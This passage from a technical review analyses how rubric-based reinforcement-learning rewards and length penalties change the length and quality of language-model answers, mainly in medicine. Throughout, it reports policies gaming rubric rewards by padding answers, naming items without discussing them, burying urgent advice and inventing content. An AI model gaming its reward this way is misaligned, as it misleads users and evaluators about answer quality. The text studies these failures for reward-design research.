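| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6%, 42.5% | +0.53 |
| Makes no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2%, 39.1% | +0.07 |
| Leaves out something specified | 5.0% | 59.4%, 53.0% | −0.09 |
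| **All avoidance criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6%, 49.6% | −0.01 |

Longer answers met more presence criteria, but length had no measurable relationship with avoidance criteria. Disclaimers improved most, and they are easy to add because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. HealthBench's rubrics are less one-sided, with 76.1% of their weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on avoidance.

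Mahmoud and colleagues say that these are correlations and don't establish a cause. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is less careful and attributes the same figures to the model exploiting presence criteria by writing more.

The correlations could also look much the same even if training had lengthened the answers for an unrelated reason. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the average over the eight checkpoints, which removes differences between easy and hard prompts but leaves the trend over training. Length and presence scores both rose during training, while avoidance scores hardly moved. Comparing several answers to the same prompt from a single checkpoint would be a better test. Each combination of domain and judge also had only one training run.

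### Judging with and without the rubric

For the medical run with the strong judge, the three reference judges also compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

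These judges were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it made them more likely to prefer the shorter answers. On HealthBench, where answers had grown less, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

### Changing the rubric on the same model

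If a shortage of avoidance criteria causes the growth, giving them more weight should reduce it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, with the same starting model and medical prompts but a different training judge. They also tried adding two general criteria to every rubric, one that every part of the answer is necessary and one that every claim is correct. In two further versions, the judge checked necessity and correctness sentence by sentence.

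| Reward | Average length, characters | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,432 | 22.6% |
| Standard rubric | 9,195 | 35.7% |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 9,106 | 36.4% |
| Two general criteria added | 8,457 | 37.6% |
| Necessity and correctness checked per sentence | 4,312 | 33.8% |
| Per-sentence check, with necessity based on the rubric | 3,533 | 32.5% |

Raising the weight of avoidance criteria barely changed length. A language model chose the new weights, and Ryu and colleagues don't say how large they were, so a bigger increase might have had more effect. But the correlations suggest another reason. Many avoidance criteria cover only one particular mistake, such as inventing eligibility rules for a treatment, and a policy can write thousands of extra characters without making that mistake.

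The per-sentence rewards combine rubric coverage with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. They use a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. If an answer covers 36% of the rubric and half of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.42. If the policy then adds 20 sentences of filler, precision falls to 25% and the reward falls to 0.30, whereas the standard rubric reward would not change.

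The last version in the table, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, divides one unit of credit for each criterion among the sentences that help meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold. Repeating a point splits the credit, so every copy can fall below the threshold and count as unnecessary.

The comparison is imperfect because the per-sentence versions also give necessity and correctness far more influence than two extra items in a long rubric would have. Still, the results show that much of the standard run's text was unnecessary. A version of FORK weighted slightly towards coverage matched the standard rubric's 35.8% with answers less than half as long.

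In one example from the standard run, a user asks whether allergies can cause a cough. The model answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts again. It recommends the same antihistamines several times before the text ends mid-sentence. Since GRPO reinforces every token of an above-average rollout, such repetition can become more likely even if it adds nothing to the score.

### Shorter answers in Health-SCORE

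Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Health-SCORE*. They grouped physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria, and a language model selected the relevant ones for each prompt, 11.5 on average. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models, which reason before replying. The judge read only the reply, and the reward had no separate length term.

| Reward | Answer tokens | Thinking tokens |
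|---|---|---|
| Before training | 683 | 536 |
| Five fixed general criteria | 601 | 503 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 425 | 447 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 | 422 |

Answers became 47% shorter and thinking 21% shorter with Health-SCORE, even though the judge never saw the thinking. The answers also scored higher when graded independently against the physicians' rubrics, so the shortening was not simply a collapse. Yang and colleagues add that short answers don't rule out gaming the reward, since a model can still rely on templates or stock disclaimers.

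The criteria explain part of the difference. One of the 29 prohibits long, redundant or verbose responses, and another prohibits inventing clinical information. On a plain reading, about six require the model to leave something out. The physicians' rubrics probably discouraged verbosity too, because the criterion against it came from a cluster of the physicians' criteria. This would help explain why answers also shrank when those rubrics were the reward, even though HealthBench as a whole has a high share of presence criteria.

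The training prompts may matter as much. Yang and colleagues put the rubric in the system message, so the policy could read what the judge would check. With Health-SCORE, these visible criteria could also include a direct instruction to be brief. In the Scale AI runs, the policy saw only the user's question and had to guess the criteria, and a broad answer covers more of the possibilities. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the medical rubric, its score from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the criteria in the prompt, but they reported scores and stability, not length.

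The tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues trained on HealthBench's health data tasks, which include turning a few facts into a structured clinical note. In their example, the original Qwen3-32B adds examination findings and treatments that the user never mentioned, while the trained model records only what it was given. The input limits how much a good answer can contain in a task like this, but not in an open question about allergies.

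Finally, Qwen3 had more to cut because its answers started at 683 tokens, compared with perhaps 450 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judging by the character count. Its answers became 12% shorter even with the five general criteria, which suggests that the model, the tasks or the prompts contributed regardless of the rubric. The experiment can't separate their effects, because all three differ from the Scale AI runs.

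### When fewer claims are safer

A reward can also make answers too short. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model to avoid unsupported claims. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge found no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise. In early runs on the DeepSeek model, responses shrank sharply within a few steps. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

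If each factual sentence has the same independent chance q of being supported, an answer with n of them has an expected reward of qⁿ, so each extra sentence lowers the expected reward. On FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about a supplied document, Qwen3-4B's answers went from 9.7 factual sentences to 4.6, according to one judge, and the share of fully supported answers rose from 46% to 86%. The starting values of 9.7 sentences and 46% imply a q of about 0.92. At that rate, shorter answers alone would have raised the share to 69%, so more than half the improvement could have come from making fewer claims.

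Wang and colleagues also rewarded useful content, giving each question a rubric of required and optional points. One combined reward weighted full support and coverage of those points equally. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B first and the DeepSeek model second. It counts factual sentences, only a rough measure of length.

| Reward | Factual sentences | Fully supported answers | Coverage score |
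|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0, 19.4 | 21%, 21% | 0.46, 0.36 |
| Full support only | 11.7, 8.6 | 41%, 51% | 0.33, 0.16 |
| Support and rubric | 23.0, 17.3 | 26%, 50% | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Rubric only | 36.0, 34.5 | 10%, 15% | 0.55, 0.53 |

For the DeepSeek model, adding the rubric doubled the number of factual sentences and nearly tripled coverage, with almost no loss of support. For Qwen3-4B, it also restored coverage, but most of the gain in support disappeared and answers became longer than before training.

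An extra sentence never lowers the reward when the rubric is used alone, but it lowers the expected combined reward unless it covers a missing point. Suppose a rubric has ten required points, each worth 0.04 of the total reward, and an answer has a 46% chance of being fully supported. With q at 0.92, another sentence lowers the expected reward for support by about 0.02, which is less than the 0.04 gained by covering a missing point.

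The same reward can therefore lengthen some answers and shorten others. Wang and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model on biographical facts with and without a reference text. According to one judge, after training on the combined reward, its answers grew from 21.3 factual sentences to 28.2 when it had the text to support its claims, and shrank from 13.9 to 5.3 when it had to rely on memory.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports that responses to maths problems became much shorter when a judge replaced the answer checker. A penalty for very short outputs made accuracy on held-out problems steadier and raised its peak by 4.7%. Responses may have shrunk because shorter solutions gave the judge fewer errors to find.

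### How well a rubric predicts length

The change in score when the policy adds one more sentence predicts whether answers will grow better than the share of presence criteria does, though that share is a useful first guess. Answers tend to grow if the extra sentence might earn credit and can't lose any, and to shrink if it can only lose credit. A developer can check this before training by adding sentences to existing answers and regrading them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this in four domains and found that rubrics reward relevant additions even when no criterion requires them, most of all in medicine.

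The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly strong at the extremes. Wang and colleagues changed only the reward, and the rubric alone produced about three to four times as many factual sentences as the support reward on both models. Ryu and colleagues also held the starting model and prompts fixed, and checking each sentence reduced growth in both medicine and science. However, these are small models, and neither project shows how much results would vary if training were repeated.

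When a rubric mixes several kinds of criteria, it is harder to predict how much answers will grow. Ryu and colleagues found that, starting from the same model, the standard rubric reward made answers 3.8 times as long in medicine but 1.7 times as long in science. In *SERPO* (2026), where the rubrics change during training, Qwen3-4B's answers grew by about 36%.

Training prompts affect answer length even without a rubric. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model with a learned reward that gives each response a single score. Its answers to general questions averaged 668 tokens before training, 400 after training on maths prompts and 729 after training on chat prompts. A developer therefore can't predict length from the rubric alone, and a short trial run with the intended model and prompts would be more reliable than counting presence criteria.

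## Is length the cause of worse answers, or a symptom?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical answers grew longer and that judges without the rubric liked them less. Their correlations are consistent with two explanations. Long answers may be worse because they are long, for instance when urgent advice comes after pages of background. In that case a length term should help. Or the reward may cause both the length and the poor content, in which case a length term would mostly produce shorter bad answers.

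The most direct test is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026. It compares training runs that differ in one respect at a time, such as the length limit or how the reward combines the criteria.

### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, with thinking switched off. Their medical prompts came from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. One judge supplied the training reward, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results. Most figures are averages over three training runs.

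They gave each medical model two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on 34 consensus criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

When the reward was the usual weighted sum of criteria, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

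One test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion is that the emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Appropriateness therefore partly measures verbosity, which makes it harder to separate from length.

The size of the loss also depends on the judge. The score fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, by 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and by only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another, but it did worst on complex responses.

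### What a summed rubric rewards

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The two right-hand columns show the changes under alternative rewards that group the criteria.

| Edit | Summed rubric | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
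| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the summed rubric, deleting the key advice changes the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase does. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item would gain about six points. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points.

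A reward equal to the weighted share of criteria met also favors easy criteria. Raising the probability of meeting one criterion by 0.1 raises the expected reward by a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, regardless of the other criteria. A correct decision about urgency requires clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while a reminder to drink fluids takes one sentence. If both have the same weight, the policy can raise its reward most easily by adding reminders. This doesn't prove that GRPO will find this strategy, but the edit test is consistent with it.

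*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also criticizes the weighted sum, for treating the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignoring dependencies between criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the gap between a judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion may be larger for some criteria than for others.

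### Combining the same criteria differently

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a checklist into two to five groups called dimensions. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the model groups 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognizing the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets every requirement in it. Each dimension also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care.

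Suppose a dimension contains an urgent referral and three easy reminders, all with equal weight. An answer with only the reminders earns 75% of the credit under a sum and nothing under grouping. Adding the referral earns the remaining 25% under a sum and the full credit under grouping. More generally, if the criteria are independent, grouping multiplies the gain from each one by the probability that the answer meets the rest of its group.

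The table shows the main medical results for the 4B model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed rubric | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Summed, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Summed, one appropriateness criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
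| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

The researchers call length "the vehicle, not the cause" and attribute the worse answers to summing the criteria. Shortening answers by 42% gained only about one point of appropriateness, while grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered slightly more. All-or-nothing credit isn't essential, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension scored 36.3.

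*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also stops easy criteria from offsetting essential ones, but does so by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

Two of the runs fit the researchers' explanation less well. Tripling the weight of critical criteria should have given the model more reason to meet them, but appropriateness didn't improve. The model may have been unable to meet those criteria more often.

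The other run added one criterion to the summed rubric: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This run did almost as well as grouping, so changing what the rubric checks can help almost as much as changing how the verdicts are combined. The researchers leave the criterion out of ProRubric because it resembles the physicians' criteria. The criterion is mainly sensitive to added text, since the training judge marked it unmet on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, on 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms, and on 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. The run's improvement therefore suggests that unnecessary material accounts for part of the loss.

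### How short were the shorter answers?

The shorter variant is a weak test of length. It halved the response limit from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 but didn't put a price on each token. Every run also had an overlong penalty, which the paper describes as starting at 4,096 tokens. If that threshold stayed fixed, no rollout under the lower limit could exceed it. (If the penalty's 4,096-token ramp moved down with the limit, it would have started at the first token, and the paper doesn't address this.)

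Answers in that variant still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the average before training. Going from extremely long to very long answers didn't help, but the result doesn't show what would happen at 3,000 characters. In one response from the summed-rubric model, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, and cutting the end off the answer wouldn't move it earlier.

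Runs with a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from drifting away from the original model, provide some evidence about shorter answers:

| Reward and penalty strength | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Summed, 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, 0.04 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 3,300 |

The first two runs have similar coverage, but the one with answers 8,200 characters longer scored 21 points lower on appropriateness. The researchers say the KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. That is mostly true of the summed rubric, but ProRubric kept nearly half its usual gain in coverage at the weaker penalty setting. The penalty restrains content as well as length, so these runs can't isolate the effect of either.

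There is better evidence that content matters when answers are similar in length. Replacing the sum with one overall score raised appropriateness by almost 11 points while shortening answers by only 9%. But ProRubric remained 17 points below the untrained model, with answers more than three times as long. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the sum across dimensions, which still rewards adding material.

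Grouping may also encourage long answers, because an answer must include every item in a dimension to earn any credit for that dimension. In the accident example, an answer that omits advice not to eat or drink earns no credit for the emergency dimension.

It is unclear from blind comparisons whether ProRubric made medical answers better overall, because the judge models disagreed. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 80% of the time.

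The training data alone don't explain the loss. The researchers also trained the 4B model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each chosen from six candidates for its high rubric score. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage roughly matched ProRubric's, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark. Using a rubric to choose among a few good answers appears much safer than optimizing against it for hundreds of steps.

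### Different results in science and writing

The researchers compared subjects using four general criteria. A response should address the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only useful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns below show how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the summed reward. The other columns show how appropriateness changed after training.

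| Subject | Name an item | Add relevant material | Trained on summed rubric | Trained on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, an answer earns nothing for just naming items, because the criteria require work such as deriving an energy threshold. Appropriateness still fell. Grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. Summing the criterion scores therefore explains less of the loss in science than in medicine.

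Whether the science answers got worse depends on how much a reader values completeness. On one set of 100 prompts, the appropriateness score fell by 12 to 13 points, about nine of them from the criterion on useful, non-repetitive material. But when the judge that gave those scores compared whole answers to the same prompts, it preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided.

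In writing, the summed rubric rewards extra material almost as much as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points, so a reward for adding text evidently doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers suggest that policies trained on writing may integrate new material instead of appending it, but they leave the question open.

### Charging for tokens directly

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) varied only the length penalty, using a learned reward model instead of a rubric. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four training runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

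Between the lowest and highest settings of λ, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. With λ at 0, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the researchers attribute the change to the penalty.

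They expect this kind of shift because expressions of doubt take up tokens and reward models tend to favour confident wording. The accuracy loss is large for a 17% cut in length, so the penalty probably changed more than just the length of the answers. A length term can therefore make answers worse even when it controls length as intended. However, the model's answers were only about 200 tokens long, so it had far less padding to remove than the medical models did.

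### Scoring quality separately from length

Evaluators have a related problem, because a model can score higher on a rubric by writing more. OpenAI adjusts for this on its health benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran several models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. For a response of L characters on HealthBench Professional:

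adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 with answers averaging 2,775 characters, and the length adjustment lowers that score to 38.4. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. On the original HealthBench, the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters. The adjustment reduces GPT-5.2 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant on that benchmark from 3.6 points to 1.0, so most of the lead came from writing more.

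The length adjustment can also account for most of a model's lead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 points on the original HealthBench before adjustment, 1.2 more than GPT-5.5 Instant. The adjustment widens that lead to 3.6 points because Sol's answers averaged only 1,514 characters. The wider lead is fair only if the estimated effect of length also holds for answers this short.

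On the consensus criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses to measure appropriateness, the length penalty is only 0.20 points per 500 characters. This implies that writing more raised the scores of OpenAI's models very slightly, whereas the Qwen models' scores fell sharply as their answers grew longer. Extra length therefore doesn't seem to always harm appropriateness, although OpenAI's models averaged only about 2,000 characters and already scored around 95.

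In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly adjusted scores for length on a Chinese medical benchmark. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and found that scores rose by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. They then subtracted points at this rate for length above the median and added them for length below it. Any answer with a safety-critical error scored zero, however much it covered. Among ten models, the adjustment left the ranking on real laboratory reports unchanged and slightly altered the ranking on standardized cases. They treat the adjustment as a sensitivity analysis because asking for detail changes content as well as length, and they estimated the effect on only two of the ten models.

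The effect of length on the score also differs greatly between models. Under the summed rubric, Qwen3-4B gained 5.5 points of coverage while writing 8,700 more characters, or about 0.3 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters would subtract 58 points from these longer answers, more than their whole score of 32.1. The penalty may suit models that write around 2,000 characters, but it can't be extended to a policy that has learned to write several times as much.

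A strong correlation between length and score doesn't show that the judge rewards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters scored 0.875, nearly the same as the 0.868 for three sets averaging about 520. The paper concludes that judges rewarded answers for covering more criteria, which tended to make them longer than other answers to the same question. If so, adjusting for length could penalize answers for being complete.

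An adjustment based on all prompts together can also overcorrect within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across all responses, the average strength of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter ones.

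Evaluators can also estimate model quality and the effect of length together from pairwise comparisons. Weng and colleagues did this for their method of rewarding brevity only in above-average answers, and the method kept its lead over the other length-control methods. However, if training made the answers longer, holding length fixed also removes from the estimate any harm the extra length caused. Adjusting for length made a large difference in *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), an experiment on empathy in language models. After the researchers altered a model's internal activity, a judge's rating of one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points, but by only 0.13 after the adjustment. They add that the adjustment can't rule out other changes caused by the intervention.

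Two models can be compared under the same token limit without estimating the effect of length. The ProRubric researchers had both trained models answer again with a maximum of 2,048 tokens, and ProRubric won 83% of decided comparisons with the summed-rubric model in medicine and 79% in science. But answers under the same limit can still differ in length. The summed-rubric model's usual medical answer is probably around 2,700 tokens, compared with roughly 2,300 for ProRubric, so the limit may have cut off more of the summed-rubric model's answers. Comparing only pairs of complete answers with similar lengths would avoid that problem.

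## Training runs with a rubric and a length penalty together

Few published experiments combine a rubric with a length penalty and then remove the penalty to measure its effect. The two most detailed ones had opposite results for accuracy. In one, which used questions about sound recordings, the penalty stopped runaway growth in length and accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy fell in the other, which used questions about long documents, and the penalty cut the model's thinking to about half its original length.

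### A price on every token

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* applies all three rewards to every response. Its method, AudioRubrics, trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, on about 40,000 questions about sound clips. A rollout with L reasoning tokens earns:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format + 0.5 × rubric score + 0.15 × (1 − L/256)

The first two terms are pass or fail, and the rubric score runs from 0 to 1. The value 256 sets the length penalty's rate, about 0.59 per thousand tokens. The paper's list of settings describes it as the target reasoning length, but nothing in the formula changes at 256 tokens. Meeting a criterion with a fifth of the rubric's weight adds 0.10 to the reward, which offsets the penalty on 171 tokens. A right answer offsets the penalty on 1,536 tokens, more than the limit of 1,024 per response, so the length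 term alone can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks of 1,000, 1,000 and 5,000 questions. Each training run adds one component to the setup in the row above.

| Training reward | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% | |
| Correctness and format | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% | Shrank almost to nothing |
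| Fixed rubrics added | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.4% | Not reported |
| Evolving rubrics added | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% | Kept growing |
| Length penalty added | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% | Stayed within a narrow band |

Correctness training nearly eliminated the written reasoning, yet accuracy on MMAU rose by 10 points, so the shortened reasoning was harmful only relative to the other runs. In one test clip, an uncle does an impression, his nephew corrects him by saying the character is Superman, and the uncle thanks him and says he has been practicing. The model trained with the correctness reward wrote one line about imitating Superman and misread the uncle's motive. The model trained with all the rewards went through the exchange and worked out that the uncle had taken the correction as praise.

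The effect of the length penalty on accuracy is much less certain than its effect on length. Adding it gained 8 questions on MMAU, 12 on MMAR and 32 on MMSU, and each reward had one training run. The paper also tried other weights for the length term. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the results were:

| Weight of the length term | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 69.0% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 69.9% | 68.8% |

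A weak penalty did worse than no penalty, which is hard to explain except as noise, and the drop is more than half the size of the gain at 0.15. The AudioRubrics team also chose 0.15 after comparing scores on these same benchmarks, which biases the final result upward. A cautious reading is that the penalty removed a lot of text without reducing accuracy, which would still mean that most of the removed text was padding.

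The rubric's design probably made the growth worse. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the eight rollouts for a question, drops every criterion that all of them meet or all of them miss, and proposes up to three new ones. It keeps at most five and reweights them to sum to one. When the policy learns to meet a criterion, a harder one replaces it, so the credit available for extra text doesn't run out as it would with a fixed rubric. The initial rubric includes a criterion for focused, efficient reasoning, but in the paper's example all eight rollouts met it, so the filter removed it.

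The same filter may explain why the penalty didn't cause a collapse. It keeps criteria on which the rollouts score differently, so even in an all-correct group, rewards usually vary with rubric score as well as length. If no criterion separates the rollouts in such a group, each gets a rubric score of 0.5, and their rewards differ only by length.

The quality of the judge mattered more than the length term. When the weaker GPT-audio-1.5 wrote and checked the rubrics, accuracy was lower than with correctness training alone. AudioRubrics repeated the comparison of the full reward with correctness training on a 3-billion-parameter model. The full reward gained 0.9, 1.0 and 2.2 points, but the paper reports no response lengths for that model.

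### A penalty that starts at 8,000 tokens

The AllSpark team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, used a length penalty that applies only outside a free zone. They worked with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model has to apply the rules, facts and procedures in a long document. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 9,625 synthetic examples, then trained it with GSPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, using a reward based on the share of rubric criteria that a judge marked as met.

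The reward has no separate answer check, but much of the rubric partly tests correctness, because each question has at least seven criteria and at least five of them must cite specific values from the document. In one run, the team penalized reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, with the penalty growing linearly until the reward reached zero at 16,000. In another, they left out the penalty and based half of the reward on meeting every criterion. CL-bench itself counts a task as solved only if the response meets every criterion.

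| Training reward | Tasks solved | Median thinking tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Share of criteria met | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Share of criteria met, with length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Half share of criteria, half all-or-nothing | 22.8% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

With the rubric alone, the model's thinking became 37% longer and its answers 72% longer, and it solved 1.8 points more tasks. It also had a higher failure rate, about 2%, on criteria that require it to avoid hallucination. The AllSpark team concludes that the model wrote more to satisfy the rubric and invented some of what it added. Outside the benchmark, the model lost 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but gained 2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

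The penalty more than reversed the growth in thinking, and the model used 47% fewer thinking tokens than before reinforcement learning. It also solved fewer tasks, scoring 3.7 points lower than with the rubric alone. With this many tasks, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so that loss is unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. Chance could more easily explain the 1.9-point drop from the starting model. The team reports one run for each reward, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

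The AllSpark team suggests that the penalty hurt tasks that require many steps of reasoning. That could explain worse performance on problems that need more than 8,000 tokens, but not why typical responses stopped at 4,000, where another 1,000 tokens of thinking would have incurred no penalty.

### Why the policy stopped so far below the threshold

The most plausible reason is the one suggested earlier for LEASH, that a policy has to average well below the threshold to keep its longer responses under it. Before training, the median on the benchmark was just below the threshold, so almost half of the responses were probably above it. If response lengths follow a log-normal distribution, which is skewed with a long right tail, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6, then moving the median from 7,626 to 4,012 would cut the share of responses above the threshold from 47% to about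 12%. If training mostly shortens all responses in proportion, keeping responses to hard tasks under the threshold also removes unpenalized tokens from responses to easy tasks.

Response lengths in DLER's run without resampling and for LEASH's small model also settled at about half their thresholds. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who wants a typical response of 8,000 tokens should probably set the threshold well above that.

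On this account, the policy could be close to the best reward it can reach. The fall in solved tasks doesn't rule that out, because the training reward gives credit for each criterion met, while the benchmark counts a task as solved only if every criterion is met. For example, on two tasks with ten criteria each, a model that meets ten criteria on one and six on the other has a rubric score of 0.8 and solves one task. If it meets nine on both, its rubric score rises to 0.9, but it solves neither. *Learning to Learn from Context* doesn't report the share of criteria that the penalized model met, so it's unclear whether its training reward fell.

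The policy may also have overshot, as in the maths experiment from *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* described earlier, where a policy kept shortening its reasoning after this had begun to reduce its reward. A training log would help to separate the two explanations. The reward would fall as responses shortened if the policy had overshot, but not if it had found a good compromise.

A penalty-free zone can also be too large. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the overlong penalty began at 4,096 tokens, but even the padded medical answers averaged well below that, so the penalty had little effect on them. The same type of penalty was therefore too weak in this project and too strong in the other, largely because of where the threshold lay relative to the model's usual response length. Counting, before training, how many rollouts exceed the threshold would reveal either problem.

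### Trading thinking for answers

The AllSpark penalty also changed how the model divided its tokens between thinking and answering. Based on median lengths, answers made up about 16% of the output before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on the rubric alone, and 30% after training with both the rubric and the penalty. Compared with the starting model, the penalized model thought for about half as long but wrote answers that were 18% longer. Total length fell by more than a third, so that figure alone would not show that the answers had grown.

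Adding the length penalty to the rubric shortened the reply from 2,569 tokens to 1,754. The reply should have stayed the same length if the penalty counted only thinking tokens and the judge read only the reply. The paper describes the penalty as applying to reasoning traces, so the model most likely had less to report after thinking less, though the penalty may have counted the whole response.

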